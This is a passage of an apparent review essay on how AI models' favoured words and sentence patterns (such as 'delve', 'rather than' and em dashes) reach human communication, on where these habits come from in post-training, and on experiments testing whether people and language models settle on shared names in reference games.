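# Conventions that AI systems introduce into human communication, and whether they become locked in

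## What a convention is and when one is locked in

People and the AI systems they use pick up wording from each other. Some of this wording is gone by the end of the conversation, but some may spread through whole communities. A phrase that has spread that far can be hard to replace, even if nobody would have chosen it on its merits.

In *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, Brennan (1996) tested whether people adopt a computer's wording in place of their own. For example, a student asks a database what college Aida attends, and the reply gives the right answer, Williams, but calls it a school. Brennan ran one experiment with typed exchanges and one with spoken ones, both using a "Wizard of Oz" simulation, in which a person plays the part of the software. When the reply used a different word without comment, users switched to it at their next opportunity 37% of the time in typing and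 58% in speech, even though their own word had worked. When the system first asked whether by "college" they meant "school", they switched 94% of the time in typing and 88% in speech. AI systems do not always adopt people's wording so easily. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) paired people with GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, in a picture-describing game, and people often proposed short names that the model did not adopt.

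If the student does switch to "school", that does not yet make it a convention. The student might just be repeating the last word on the screen, or using it as a precaution because they expect computers to be inflexible. Whether it is a convention depends on why the student keeps using the word and who else uses it.

### Lewis's account of convention

The philosopher W. V. Quine objected to the familiar claim that language rests on convention. He argued that conventions are agreements, and that nobody ever agreed on what words should mean, since people would have needed a language to reach the first agreement. Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, replied that a convention needs no agreement, only a recurring problem of the kind he called a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose and there is more than one way for the choices to fit together.

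Two people, A and B, who have to call the same thing by some name are in that position. Here is the simplest version, with A's payoff first in each cell and B's second:

| | B says "school" | B says "college" |
|---|---|---|
| **A says "school"** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A says "college"** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both say "school" and A alone changes, A drops from 1 to 0, and the same goes for B. So neither has a reason to move. But exactly the same is true if both say "college". Game theorists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium, and nothing in the table favours one over the other. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) has the same payoffs for two friends choosing between restaurants.)

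Precedent usually breaks the tie. If "school" worked yesterday, even by luck, each person has some reason to expect the other to try it today, and therefore a reason to use it. Using it again sets another precedent for tomorrow. Lewis thought this cycle of expectation and conformity could go on indefinitely.

His full definition is stricter than that sketch. A regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if the following hold, and if it is common knowledge that they hold (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

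1. Everyone follows the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone wants it to be universal, so long as all but one at most are already following it.
5. There is a rival regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would want to be universal on the same terms.

The fifth clause makes a convention arbitrary, and critics have disputed it. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. On Lewis's definition they have no linguistic conventions, because they know of no alternative. Burge thought this was plainly wrong, because they could have learned another language with about the same effort and it would have served them as well, whatever they believe. His objection matters a good deal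 for AI, because someone who picks up a turn of phrase from a chatbot may not know there were alternatives. Others, including Margaret Gilbert, have objected that Lewis requires nearly complete conformity, when a circle of friends can have a convention of sending thank-you notes that most of them neglect.

Both complaints seem right, but a looser definition avoids them. A convention is a way of communicating that members of a community keep to because they expect one another to, though another way would have worked. Whether someone is following a convention therefore depends on their reason for communicating that way. "Delve" is a common example of an AI-favoured word, meaning one that models use markedly more often than people did before chatbots. A researcher is following a convention if they write "delve" because papers in their field now sound like that and they expect reviewers to notice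 its absence, but not if they leave it in because a chatbot put it there and it reads well enough. We cannot distinguish these two cases by counting how often "delve" appears in published papers.

### How two people settle on a name

Psychologists have studied the process at the smallest scale with the reference game, in which one partner describes a picture so that the other can pick it out, over many rounds. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran the best-known version with eight pairs of Stanford students. The partners sat on either side of an opaque screen, each with the same 12 cards showing tangrams, which are black figures, some vaguely like people, made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each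 pair did six trials, with a new order each time.

One director began by describing a figure as looking like a person ice skating, except with two arms stuck out in front. On the second trial, the director called it the person ice skating that has two arms. By the fourth, the description was "the ice skater", and it stayed that way. Across all the pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the last, and their turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. Matchers misplaced only 2% of the figures.

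Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that partners were relying on descriptions they had already accepted together, and not just on elimination. Fewer candidates remain as a pair works through the cards, so less description is needed. On the first trial, descriptions shrank by 4.6 words with each position filled, but by the sixth the drop was only 0.4 words per position. If elimination alone explained the shorter descriptions, it should have helped as much on the sixth trial as on the first.

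On their account, the director and matcher settle on a phrase together. The director proposes one, and the matcher can accept it, query it or offer something else. Matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements in the first trial and on 3% in the last. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had earlier found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could talk back. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) later described the task in terms close to Lewis's, as a coordination problem that partners solve by collaborating.

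Brennan and Herbert Clark then asked what the partners had agreed to. In experiments that Brennan summarises, pairs matched cards that included one particular dog, shoe, car and fish. At first there was only one fish, so "fish" was enough. Then the experimenters added other fish, so people needed something like "the rainbow fish", and later took the extra fish away. Between 46% and 52% of the time, people kept using exactly the same specific term after it had become more specific than necessary. If they had simply been choosing the shortest adequate word, they would have gone straight back to "fish". They kept the term more often if they had used it for four rounds rather than one, and less often if the experimenters gave them a new partner.

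Brennan and Clark used the term "conceptual pact" for a temporary agreement between two particular partners on what to call something. The best evidence that this is an agreement and not just a habit is that speakers tend to change their wording when their partner changes. The evidence is not conclusive because, as Brennan points out, a newcomer may prompt the experienced speaker to return to the plain word, and would then be responsible for some of the change.

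### From a pact to a convention

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, distinguish pacts from conventions. A pact belongs to one pair, who can renegotiate it at any time, while a convention holds across a community and outlasts any particular pair. Lewis would not have drawn this distinction. For him, two people in a rowing boat who fall into a rhythm have a convention for as long as the rhythm lasts. Much of the research on AI follows him, at least in vocabulary. The title of Jones and colleagues' paper, for example, refers to conventions, though the players are pairs who meet for 50 rounds.

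The narrower usage is worth keeping because evidence for a pact is very weak evidence for a convention. In one of Brennan and Clark's studies, each pair of speakers used terms consistently, but the chance that two different pairs would choose the same term for the same ordinary object was only 10%.

In the human experiments, every pair was made up of different people, so nothing made the pairs' labels converge. A single chatbot model, however, can take part in an enormous number of conversations at once. If it tends to offer the same word in all of them, and people tend to accept it, users everywhere will end up with the same word, though each experiences it as a private understanding. The word would not be a convention until users began to expect it from one another, but this process can bring them close to one without anyone intending it.

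### How a model's wording reaches people

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which word comes next. With only this training, it would continue a piece of text in any manner the text made likely. Developers therefore shape how it answers through further training, called post-training, which often uses people's ratings of its answers. A chatbot is a post-trained model that people use through a chat window.

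A model can also start using a user's word during a conversation, because the word is now part of the text it is continuing. Its stored parameters don't change. Unless the developer keeps the exchange and uses it later, the word has no effect on the model after the conversation ends, while the person may keep using a word they picked up from the model. So even if both adapt equally during a conversation, the lasting effects on them may differ.

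Conversation is the most obvious route by which conventions pass from models to people, and the one most like a reference game, since the user can object. A second route is text that a model writes or edits, such as emails, articles, or a student's essay with the suggestions accepted. Readers of that text cannot reply to the model and may not know one was involved. This route also complicates research, because a word the model introduced can be published under the name of someone who would never use it unprompted. A corpus of published writing can therefore change a great deal without any change in people's own vocabulary.

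The third route is through other people. Someone who has never used a chatbot picks up "delve" from a colleague, who got it from a chatbot or from another colleague. This route is the hardest to trace, and it matters most for lock-in because it can keep spreading the word after models have stopped using it.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

If a word becomes more common after chatbots arrive, that alone shows only that its total use has risen.

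Entrenchment is the strengthening of a word in one speaker's memory through repeated exposure. Using a word immediately after encountering it is poor evidence of entrenchment. In Brennan's experiments, users who referred to the same thing again immediately adopted the system's term 72% of the time in typing and 87% in speech. Users who had asked about several other things in between adopted it 59% of the time in both. These figures are averaged over replies with and without a query. Some of the effect therefore wore off within a single session, and the experiments could not show how much of the rest would have lasted a week.

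Uniformity means less variation between different people's language. It can increase without a word becoming more common, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose four writers use a word 0, 2, 4 and 6 times in every ten thousand words, an average of 3. If each of them adds three uses, the rates become 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the average doubles but the writers differ as much as before. If they all move to 3 instead, the average stays the same and the differences disappear. A graph of the word's overall frequency would show a large rise in the first case and a flat line in the second.

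A convention is locked in when it persists after its original source is gone and is hard to replace, even with an equal or better one. A word can be widespread, well remembered, and used at much the same rate by everyone without being locked in, because it could still fade within a year after AI models stop using it.

### The test of lock-in

There are two things to find out, then. Does the convention survive when its source stops supplying it? And what does leaving it cost?

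An example from Lewis shows that a convention can persist without being locked in to any serious degree. Four campers keep wasting effort by looking for firewood in the same places, so they agree that Morgan will go north, Jones east, Owen south and Griffith west. Years pass and they forget the agreement. Thomas, who never heard of it, replaces Morgan. Each man still goes in his own direction, because that way he has the ground to himself. The convention has outlasted the agreement that started it. A camper who switches to someone else's direction on his own may find no wood, but the four of them could easily agree on a new arrangement.

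The Welsh language, another of Lewis's examples, is harder to change. A Welsh speaker whose neighbours switched to another language would want to follow them but would first have to learn it, and the speakers of a language can't all switch after a single conversation. The side of the road people drive on is somewhere in the middle. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, and changing sides took a coordinated national effort, but it could be done on a set date, unlike a change in vocabulary.

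Let *b* be what each of two people gets when both use the current word, and *m* what each gets when one of them uses a different one. A person who switches alone loses *b* − *m*. In the payoff table *b* is 1 and *m* is 0, so that person loses everything. Now suppose a rival word would be worth 1.5 to each of them if both used it. The first to switch still falls from 1 to 0, so the worse word stays in use. A convention can therefore trap people who would all prefer another. Robert Sugden has argued more generally that established conventions can resist newcomers who try to start a different one. Formal models of how conventions spread address how many people have to switch together before the rest follow.

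But the trap depends on *m* being low. If everyone understands either word, *m* might be 0.95, and someone who switches loses only 0.05. Someone who writes "explore" instead of "delve" is in roughly this position, because readers understand both. An AI-favoured word of this kind could stay in use for decades and still fail the second half of the test, unless people came to need it for something other than being understood, such as sounding competent to an editor. For the systems Brennan had in mind in 1996, *m* could be close to zero. Many speech interfaces of the time accepted only a limited vocabulary, and she advised designers to have them output only words they could also process as input, so that users would drift towards terms that worked. A user of such a system who went back to "college" might get no answer.

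## Where the wording that models favour comes from

Brennan's advice assumed that designers choose a system's words, but developers of language models mostly don't. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, learned by predicting text that people had written, yet it doesn't always use words as often as people do. When Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had it write abstracts for biomedical papers, it used "delves" 183 times per million words, compared with about 0.3 in the human-written abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

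### Measuring overuse

How often a model uses a word depends on the subject, so word counts alone don't show which words it favours. A model writing about heart surgery will use "artery" a lot, and so will a surgeon. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares human texts with versions of the same texts that OpenAI's models had edited. The subject stays the same, so most of the difference in wording comes from the model. Each word's "GPT score" is the log-odds ratio between the two sets of texts, combined across several datasets, editing instructions and models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo).

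If a word makes up a share *h* of the human text and a share *g* of the edited text, the log-odds ratio is

ln { [*g* / (1 − *g*)] ÷ [*h* / (1 − *h*)] }

Zero means equal use, and a positive number means the model uses the word more. Here are three words with invented frequencies, supposing that each set of texts is a million words long:

| Word | Uses in human text | Uses in edited text | Odds ratio | Log-odds ratio |
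|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 10 | 200 | 20.0 | 3.00 |
| important | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| very | 800 | 400 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

Suppose "important" gains 500 uses and "delve" gains only 190, but the odds of "delve" rise twentyfold. A ranking by change in odds then places "delve" far higher. Such a ranking puts the most distinctive words at the top, though they may account for little of the total change in a text. In the real data, "delve" is at or near the top for the early GPT models, while GPT-5's preference for it is much weaker.

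The ratio can't be calculated if people never use the word, because that would mean dividing by zero. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, avoided this by adding a half to every count. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language to continue, then compared 12-word stretches of its continuations with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 16 of the human continuations and 5,180 of the model's, which gives ln(5,180.5 / 16.5), or 5.75. "Additionally" ranked highest, appearing in none of the human continuations and 421 of the model's. The design may have raised its score, because a word that usually opens a sentence rarely belongs in the second half of one.

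### The search for a cause

Juzek and Ward looked for words that ChatGPT had probably spread in scientific writing. In 26.7 million PubMed abstracts, they found about 7,300 words that had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. Starting with the steepest rises, they discarded words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 that they couldn't explain. They then had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. GPT-3.5 used 21 of the 50 words significantly more than the human authors had. Each word form counts separately, so "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" are four of the 21. Others include "intricate", "showcasing" and "underscores".

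Juzek and Ward tested the simplest explanation for why models favour these words, which is that they were common in the training text. OpenAI hasn't published that text, so they checked the sort of material it probably contained: scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia. "Delves" never exceeded 3.2 uses per million words in any of them. They also tested a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of countries such as Nigeria, where AI companies hire people to rate answers. No national variety stood out in the International Corpus of English, but that corpus has only about a million words for most varieties, which is very little for a word that people use about once in a million.

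The model's design was harder to test because nobody outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-3.5. Juzek and Ward used Meta's Llama 2 as a stand-in because Meta had released it both as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as a chat model with the same architecture and additional post-training. They gave each version the human abstracts and GPT-3.5's rewritten ones, and calculated per-word entropy, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. The two kinds of abstract were almost equally predictable to the base model (1.616 for human, 1.633 for AI), but the AI abstracts were clearly more predictable to the chat model (0.886, against 1.051 for human).

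So post-training had moved Llama 2 towards the style of GPT-3.5, which is evidence against architecture as the main cause. But GPT-3.5's abstracts have many features besides "delve", and any of them could have produced the difference. The comparison also does not separate the effect of human ratings from that of the rest of post-training, which includes learning from sample dialogues.

### What raters prefer

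Human ratings are the most plausible source of the wording that models favour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose. If raters slightly favoured answers containing "intricate", the model would learn to use the word more. Juzek and Ward suspected that hurried raters treat such words as a sign of quality, because judging the content takes longer.

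Juzek and Ward's first test of this failed. They recruited 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, though the difference was not statistically significant. The preference was clearer when the abstract with the words had "delve" in its first sentence (p = 0.023), perhaps because people had already learned to associate it with ChatGPT. The method was also at fault, because Juzek and Ward had instructed GPT-3.5 to work the words in, and forcing a word like "surpasses" into an abstract where it doesn't fit makes the abstract worse.

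Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a better design. They first had the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 (3B) each continue 9,853 half-abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the post-trained version 51.4 times. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 125. They then had the post-trained version write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, without asking for particular words, and paired those that happened to contain the most and the fewest of the words it had come to favour. They recruited 400 people, nine in ten of them from Africa, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding almost half for inattention and similar problems. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

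The preference is small, but Juzek and Ward think that repeating it over a great many comparisons in training is enough to turn it into a strong habit. Their result is only suggestive. They didn't train a model on these ratings, so they never observed the habit forming. The paired abstracts may also have differed in ways other than vocabulary. To avoid the backlash against "delve", they had removed every abstract containing any of the original 21 words, so the experiment didn't test "delve" directly. Participants chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced".

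### A habit whose source is known

Outside researchers have to infer what post-training rewards, but OpenAI can inspect its own reward signals. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company's models kept putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, OpenAI had noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal meant to encourage this personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures.

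The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI also found many such mentions in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality and mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

This is the best evidence that rewards can give a model a verbal habit nobody intended. It cannot show whether ordinary raters led GPT-3.5 to favour "delve", because the reward in this case was for playfulness.

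### Sentence patterns

Users complain at least as much about sentences that deny one thing in order to assert another, like "This is not just a course but a journey." Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied a relative of this pattern, the phrase "rather than". They had several models write whole papers on language technology, giving them only the titles and abstracts of real papers. These are the rates in first drafts based on papers from 2019:

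| Author | Papers | "Rather than" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 200 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 200 | 1.62 |
| GPT-6-sol | 200 | 1.98 |
| Human authors (smaller set) | 45 | 0.07 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 45 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 45 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 | 0.75 |

So this habit is newer than "delve". GPT-4o, from 2024, doesn't have it.

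Zamaraeva and colleagues tested whether raters reward contrastive wording, using four public datasets in which a judge had chosen the better of two answers. Allowing for length, "rather than" raised an answer's odds of being chosen by 37% and 24% in the two datasets with human judges. With AI judges, it raised the odds by 9% in one dataset and had no effect in the other. "Not only X but Y" and its variants raised the odds in all four datasets. The researchers also tested four open reward models, programs that learn from such choices and then score answers during training. All four gave a sentence a higher score with its "rather than" clause than with an equally long clause that contained no contrast.

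Results from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have released versions from successive stages of post-training, count against this explanation. The model used "rather than" 0.04 times per thousand words before preference training, 0.09 times just after it and 0.04 times at the end. Its preference data was the one of the four datasets with the 9% effect, so training on data with a mild preference for the phrase did not make the model use it often. The test is weak, because Tülu's papers were short and contained very few uses. But it does show that post-training doesn't always lead to frequent use, and Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that the source is probably in the commercial developers' own data and objectives, which they couldn't inspect.

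"Rather than" may help a model earn rewards for seeming honest, because it lets the model name a stronger claim and then decline to make it. In one dataset, models answered under randomly assigned instructions. The odds of "rather than" were 15% higher when they were told to be honest than when they were told to be helpful, and the odds of "not only X but Y" were 32% lower. If the phrase does serve a purpose that training rewards, suppressing it may just lead models to use another phrase for the same purpose. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 per thousand words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. But the model seldom replaced one with the other within the same sentence.

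Whether a pattern counts as overuse also depends on the genre. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted "not X but Y" and similar forms in text by three sizes of Claude model. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per ten thousand words, compared with 14.9 in human speeches. In informal answers to questions, the models used them less than people did, 1.3 times compared with 8.2. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres, and the human speeches were at least a century old. *Not X, but When* (2026) treats the construction as a tic of models writing in Mandarin as well.

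### Dashes and layout

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 models from five companies for essays on ten everyday topics and counted the em dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per thousand words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and DeepSeek V3 used 7.0. Meta's two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so some people use more than any of the models. Readers may notice em dashes partly because people, unlike models, often have to take extra steps to produce one. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out that most keyboards have no key for it.

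Freeburg connects the dash to layout. Much of the well-organised text online uses markdown, a set of plain-text symbols for headings, bullet points and bold type, in which dashes often mark boundaries. Raters then reward answers that look organised. When told to write plain prose, the models dropped almost all their headings and bullets, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 dashes per thousand words. On this account, the models kept the dash because it is also ordinary punctuation.

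The first half of that explanation is speculative, because the em dash isn't a markdown symbol. There is better evidence that post-training affects how often models use dashes. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 dashes per thousand words and the post-trained version used none, so post-training seems to add dashes at one company but removed them at another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also said that the company adjusted how often ChatGPT uses them.

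### Whether different companies' models sound alike

Different models favour some of the same wording. A team from the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. According to sharmaashish's *AI has a "tell" and humans can now spot it*, the answers fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe an iPhone case. A single model can also favour words with similar meanings in different languages. Juzek found that verbs meaning "emphasize" were among GPT-4.1-mini's most overused words in 24 of 34 languages.

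Individual words vary more between models. Fast Company Middle East describes a study in which GPT-4o favoured "utilize", DeepSeek "certainly" and Gemini "essentially". Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* reports that the linguist Rudnicka compared texts about diabetes and found that ChatGPT and Gemini differed about as much as two human authors do. ChatGPT wrote "glucose" where Gemini wrote "blood sugar". Models can also use the same phrase differently. GPT-6-sol's uses of "rather than" disparaged the rejected option much more than those of Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did.

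Someone who switches from one company's chatbot to another's will avoid some of the first one's favoured words, but probably not its contrasts or stock metaphors.

There is little evidence on the newest models beyond the counts of "rather than". Zamaraeva and colleagues cite an industry study in which GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrasing in general at about 12 times the human rate. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed eight developers' models as of 1 October 2026 and found few measurements that allowed a fair comparison. Most of their evidence was users' impressions, which conflict. Some users of xAI's Grok 4.7 complained of long preambles and recurring vocabulary, while several reviewers found Opus 5.5 less formulaic than earlier models. Developers can also change a model without renaming it, as Xiaomi did when it replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro three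 days after its launch to stop it repeating itself when using software tools.

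## Whether a person and a model can settle on shared names

Two people who keep talking about the same odd-looking object usually end up with a short name for it, but in most experiments so far, a person and a language model don't. Two copies of one model can do better than two people, so the difficulty seems to come from pairing a person with a model.

### Ten figures, fifty rounds

Jones and colleagues ran the most direct test, with GPT-5 set to low reasoning effort. Both players saw the same ten tangrams. The director typed a description of one of them, the matcher clicked on a figure, and both then saw whether it was the right one. They swapped roles every round. The 50 rounds were split into five blocks of ten, and each figure came up once per block. Unlike the Stanford students in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment, the matcher couldn't reply, so the players had to learn from whether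 each choice was right.

The 109 human participants came from a university's undergraduate pool. Each played with either another student or GPT-5, and the instructions called the other player only a "partner". GPT-5 also played with copies of itself. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the students, plus some rules on formatting.

To measure whether a pair stuck to its wording, the researchers compared each description with the pair's previous description of the same figure. They divided the number of different words that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either, which gives 1 for identical vocabulary and 0 for none in common. These are the changes from the beginning of the game to the end:

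| Pair | Accuracy | Words per description | Overlap with previous description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to 70% | 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | about twice the human figure at the end |

The human pairs behaved much as pairs had in 1986. The mixed pairs improved at about the same rate but started much lower, and after 50 rounds they were still less accurate than two human strangers in their first ten. The model pairs started as badly as the mixed pairs but reached 86% accuracy in the second block. From the fourth block on, they made almost no mistakes, though they still wrote a paragraph every time.

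The copies of GPT-5 must have learned something during the game, because they started poorly. If they had simply understood each other's descriptions, they would have done well immediately.

Overlap is harder to interpret because it falls when a description gets shorter. Suppose "dancer leaping, left arm raised" becomes "leaping dancer". The pair has kept its name for the figure, but only two of the five words remain, so the score is 0.4. A pair that repeats a 56-word description almost unchanged scores close to 1. The human pairs' score of 0.43 therefore understates how faithfully they kept to their names.

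Jones and colleagues noticed three things that might explain why the mixed pairs did so badly. First, GPT-5 was wordy, and people wrote longer messages to it than to each other. Second, people mostly said what a figure looked like, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 mostly listed triangles and their positions. Descriptions that gave only a likeness made up 68% of the total in human pairs and 5% in model pairs. Third, directors generally reused more of a description if it had worked the last time, but GPT-5 did this only when its matcher was another copy of GPT-5, not when it was a person.

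### Making the model brief

A second experiment tested whether changing the model's style would solve the problem. The researchers wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to describe figures by what they resembled, to keep its messages very short, and to shorten them further as the game went on. With this prompt, GPT-5 might begin with "leaping dancer" and a list of identifying details, and end with just "leaping dancer". The researchers collected 39 games with the original prompt, 39 with the new one, and 32 between two people.

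The new prompt produced all the intended changes. Messages in the mixed pairs were now about as long as those in human pairs, and 53% were pure likenesses. Once a description had worked, GPT-5 also reused more of it. But accuracy rose only slightly (p = 0.04) and remained far below that of the human pairs. Overlap didn't rise significantly and also stayed below the human level. Two copies of GPT-5 playing with the same prompt were brief, consistent and very accurate.

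So neither wordiness nor the habit of listing triangles can be the main reason that people and GPT-5 fail to settle on names. The experiment also weakens another explanation, that people stop trying once they realise they are dealing with a machine. Only 12% of participants took GPT-5 for a person when it had the original prompt. With the new prompt 59% did, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but the gap in accuracy remained.

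Jones and colleagues think the remaining difference comes from people and models interpreting the figures differently. If a shape looks like a dancer to one partner and a bird to the other, "the dancer" will keep failing, however short the name is and however consistently they use it. This is plausible, but they reached it by excluding other explanations and didn't measure interpretation directly. It also doesn't easily explain why pairs of GPT-5 copies, which presumably interpret a picture in the same way, got 44% of the figures wrong in the first block. Whatever the copies have in common must mainly help them learn from feedback.

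The prompt may also have contributed to the gap. The researchers refined it by watching GPT-5 play against itself, so it may produce a style of label that suits GPT-5. A prompt refined in games with people might have worked better.

### The baskets

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* that even two copies of a model got worse with practice. Their game was closer to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's. The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher had to find them among 18 and put them in the same order. The partners could chat freely and kept the same roles for four rounds, with the same baskets in a new order each time. The model was GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off.

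| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |

In the transcripts, one human pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent", a name the matcher had helped to create. Another pair referred to a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time", which nobody else would understand. GPT-5.2, by contrast, wrote long descriptions in every round as director, and as matcher it tended to repeat the whole description back and ask for confirmation. In one game, the human director kept trying to settle on a name for a rabbit-shaped basket and even adopted the model's detail about its feet. By the fourth round the director had shortened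 the name to "the front facing rabbit with feet", and the model confirmed it as the front-facing rabbit with red eyes and little feet.

When GPT-5.2 directed, it also made mistakes in the later rounds, describing baskets in the wrong order or repeating one that the matcher had already placed. Some human matchers asked questions at first and then seem to have given up.

Jones and colleagues' model pairs reached 99%, while Zeng and colleagues' fell to 77%. Several researchers from both teams then worked together to find out why the results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 basket games between copies of the same model, half with GPT-5.2 and half with the newer GPT-5.5. In half the games, they told the director to be "concise but informative", as in the original basket prompt. In the other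 half, they required the shortest possible descriptions, with only one or two words in later rounds, as in Jones and colleagues' second prompt.

With the gentler prompt, both models stayed wordy. GPT-5.2 pairs used about 1,250 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs about 710. The blunt prompt cut these totals by 63% and 76%, respectively. GPT-5.5 described all 12 baskets in 59 words in the first round and 33 in the fifth, fewer than three per basket. It used labels like "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and accuracy was 97.5%. Brevity reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy more, to 92.5% in the last round, because a label like "dark round basket" could fit more than one basket.

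Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies' results differed because of their prompts. The prompt does affect whether descriptions get shorter, but the earlier results didn't conflict on length, since Jones and colleagues' model pairs also didn't shorten their descriptions with an ordinary prompt. The earlier results did conflict on accuracy, but the prompt's style can't explain that, because accuracy in the new games was high with both prompts.

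A better explanation is that the model couldn't look back at the earlier pictures. In the original basket game, the program showed GPT-5.2 only the current round's picture, on the grounds that a human player could no longer see the earlier ones either. But a person would remember what the baskets looked like, while the model had only the old conversation, with nothing to connect its words to the baskets. Its instructions also included the misleading statement that the feedback from previous rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets". In the new games, the model could see all the earlier pictures and was told that the same baskets would return. Reasoning may also matter, since accuracy in the last round was 92% or 100% in one or two extra sessions of the original game with reasoning turned on. Because the follow-up changed several things at once, it can't show which of them mattered most.

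The same missing pictures could also explain GPT-5.2's mistakes as a director in the mixed pairs, which badly misled its human partners. The follow-up included no human players, so it didn't test this. Jones and colleagues' experiment is therefore the stronger evidence that mixed pairs fail, because their model could see earlier rounds and still couldn't settle on names with people.

Other companies' models have also done poorly. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell (2025) tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on tangrams, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, and the model pairs formed nothing comparable. Zeng and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy in the first round was 25% with one assignment of roles and 33% with the other, lower than either kind of mixed human pair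 had at the start. This fits the idea that partners need to interpret pictures in similar ways, but it rests on one or two sessions per arrangement, all with the faulty memory.

### Misunderstandings that nobody repairs

People settle on a shared name partly by asking for more detail when a description isn't enough. Models ask at the wrong times. When a partner described baskets to GPT-5.2, it asked for confirmation almost routinely, whether or not there was any doubt. Other models hardly ask at all.

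In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had people direct GPT-4.1 in a puzzle. The person saw a target pattern of four pieces, and the model had to find those pieces among 24 that were easy to confuse. The model's descriptions of its choices were often vague, and sometimes just repeated the person's description.

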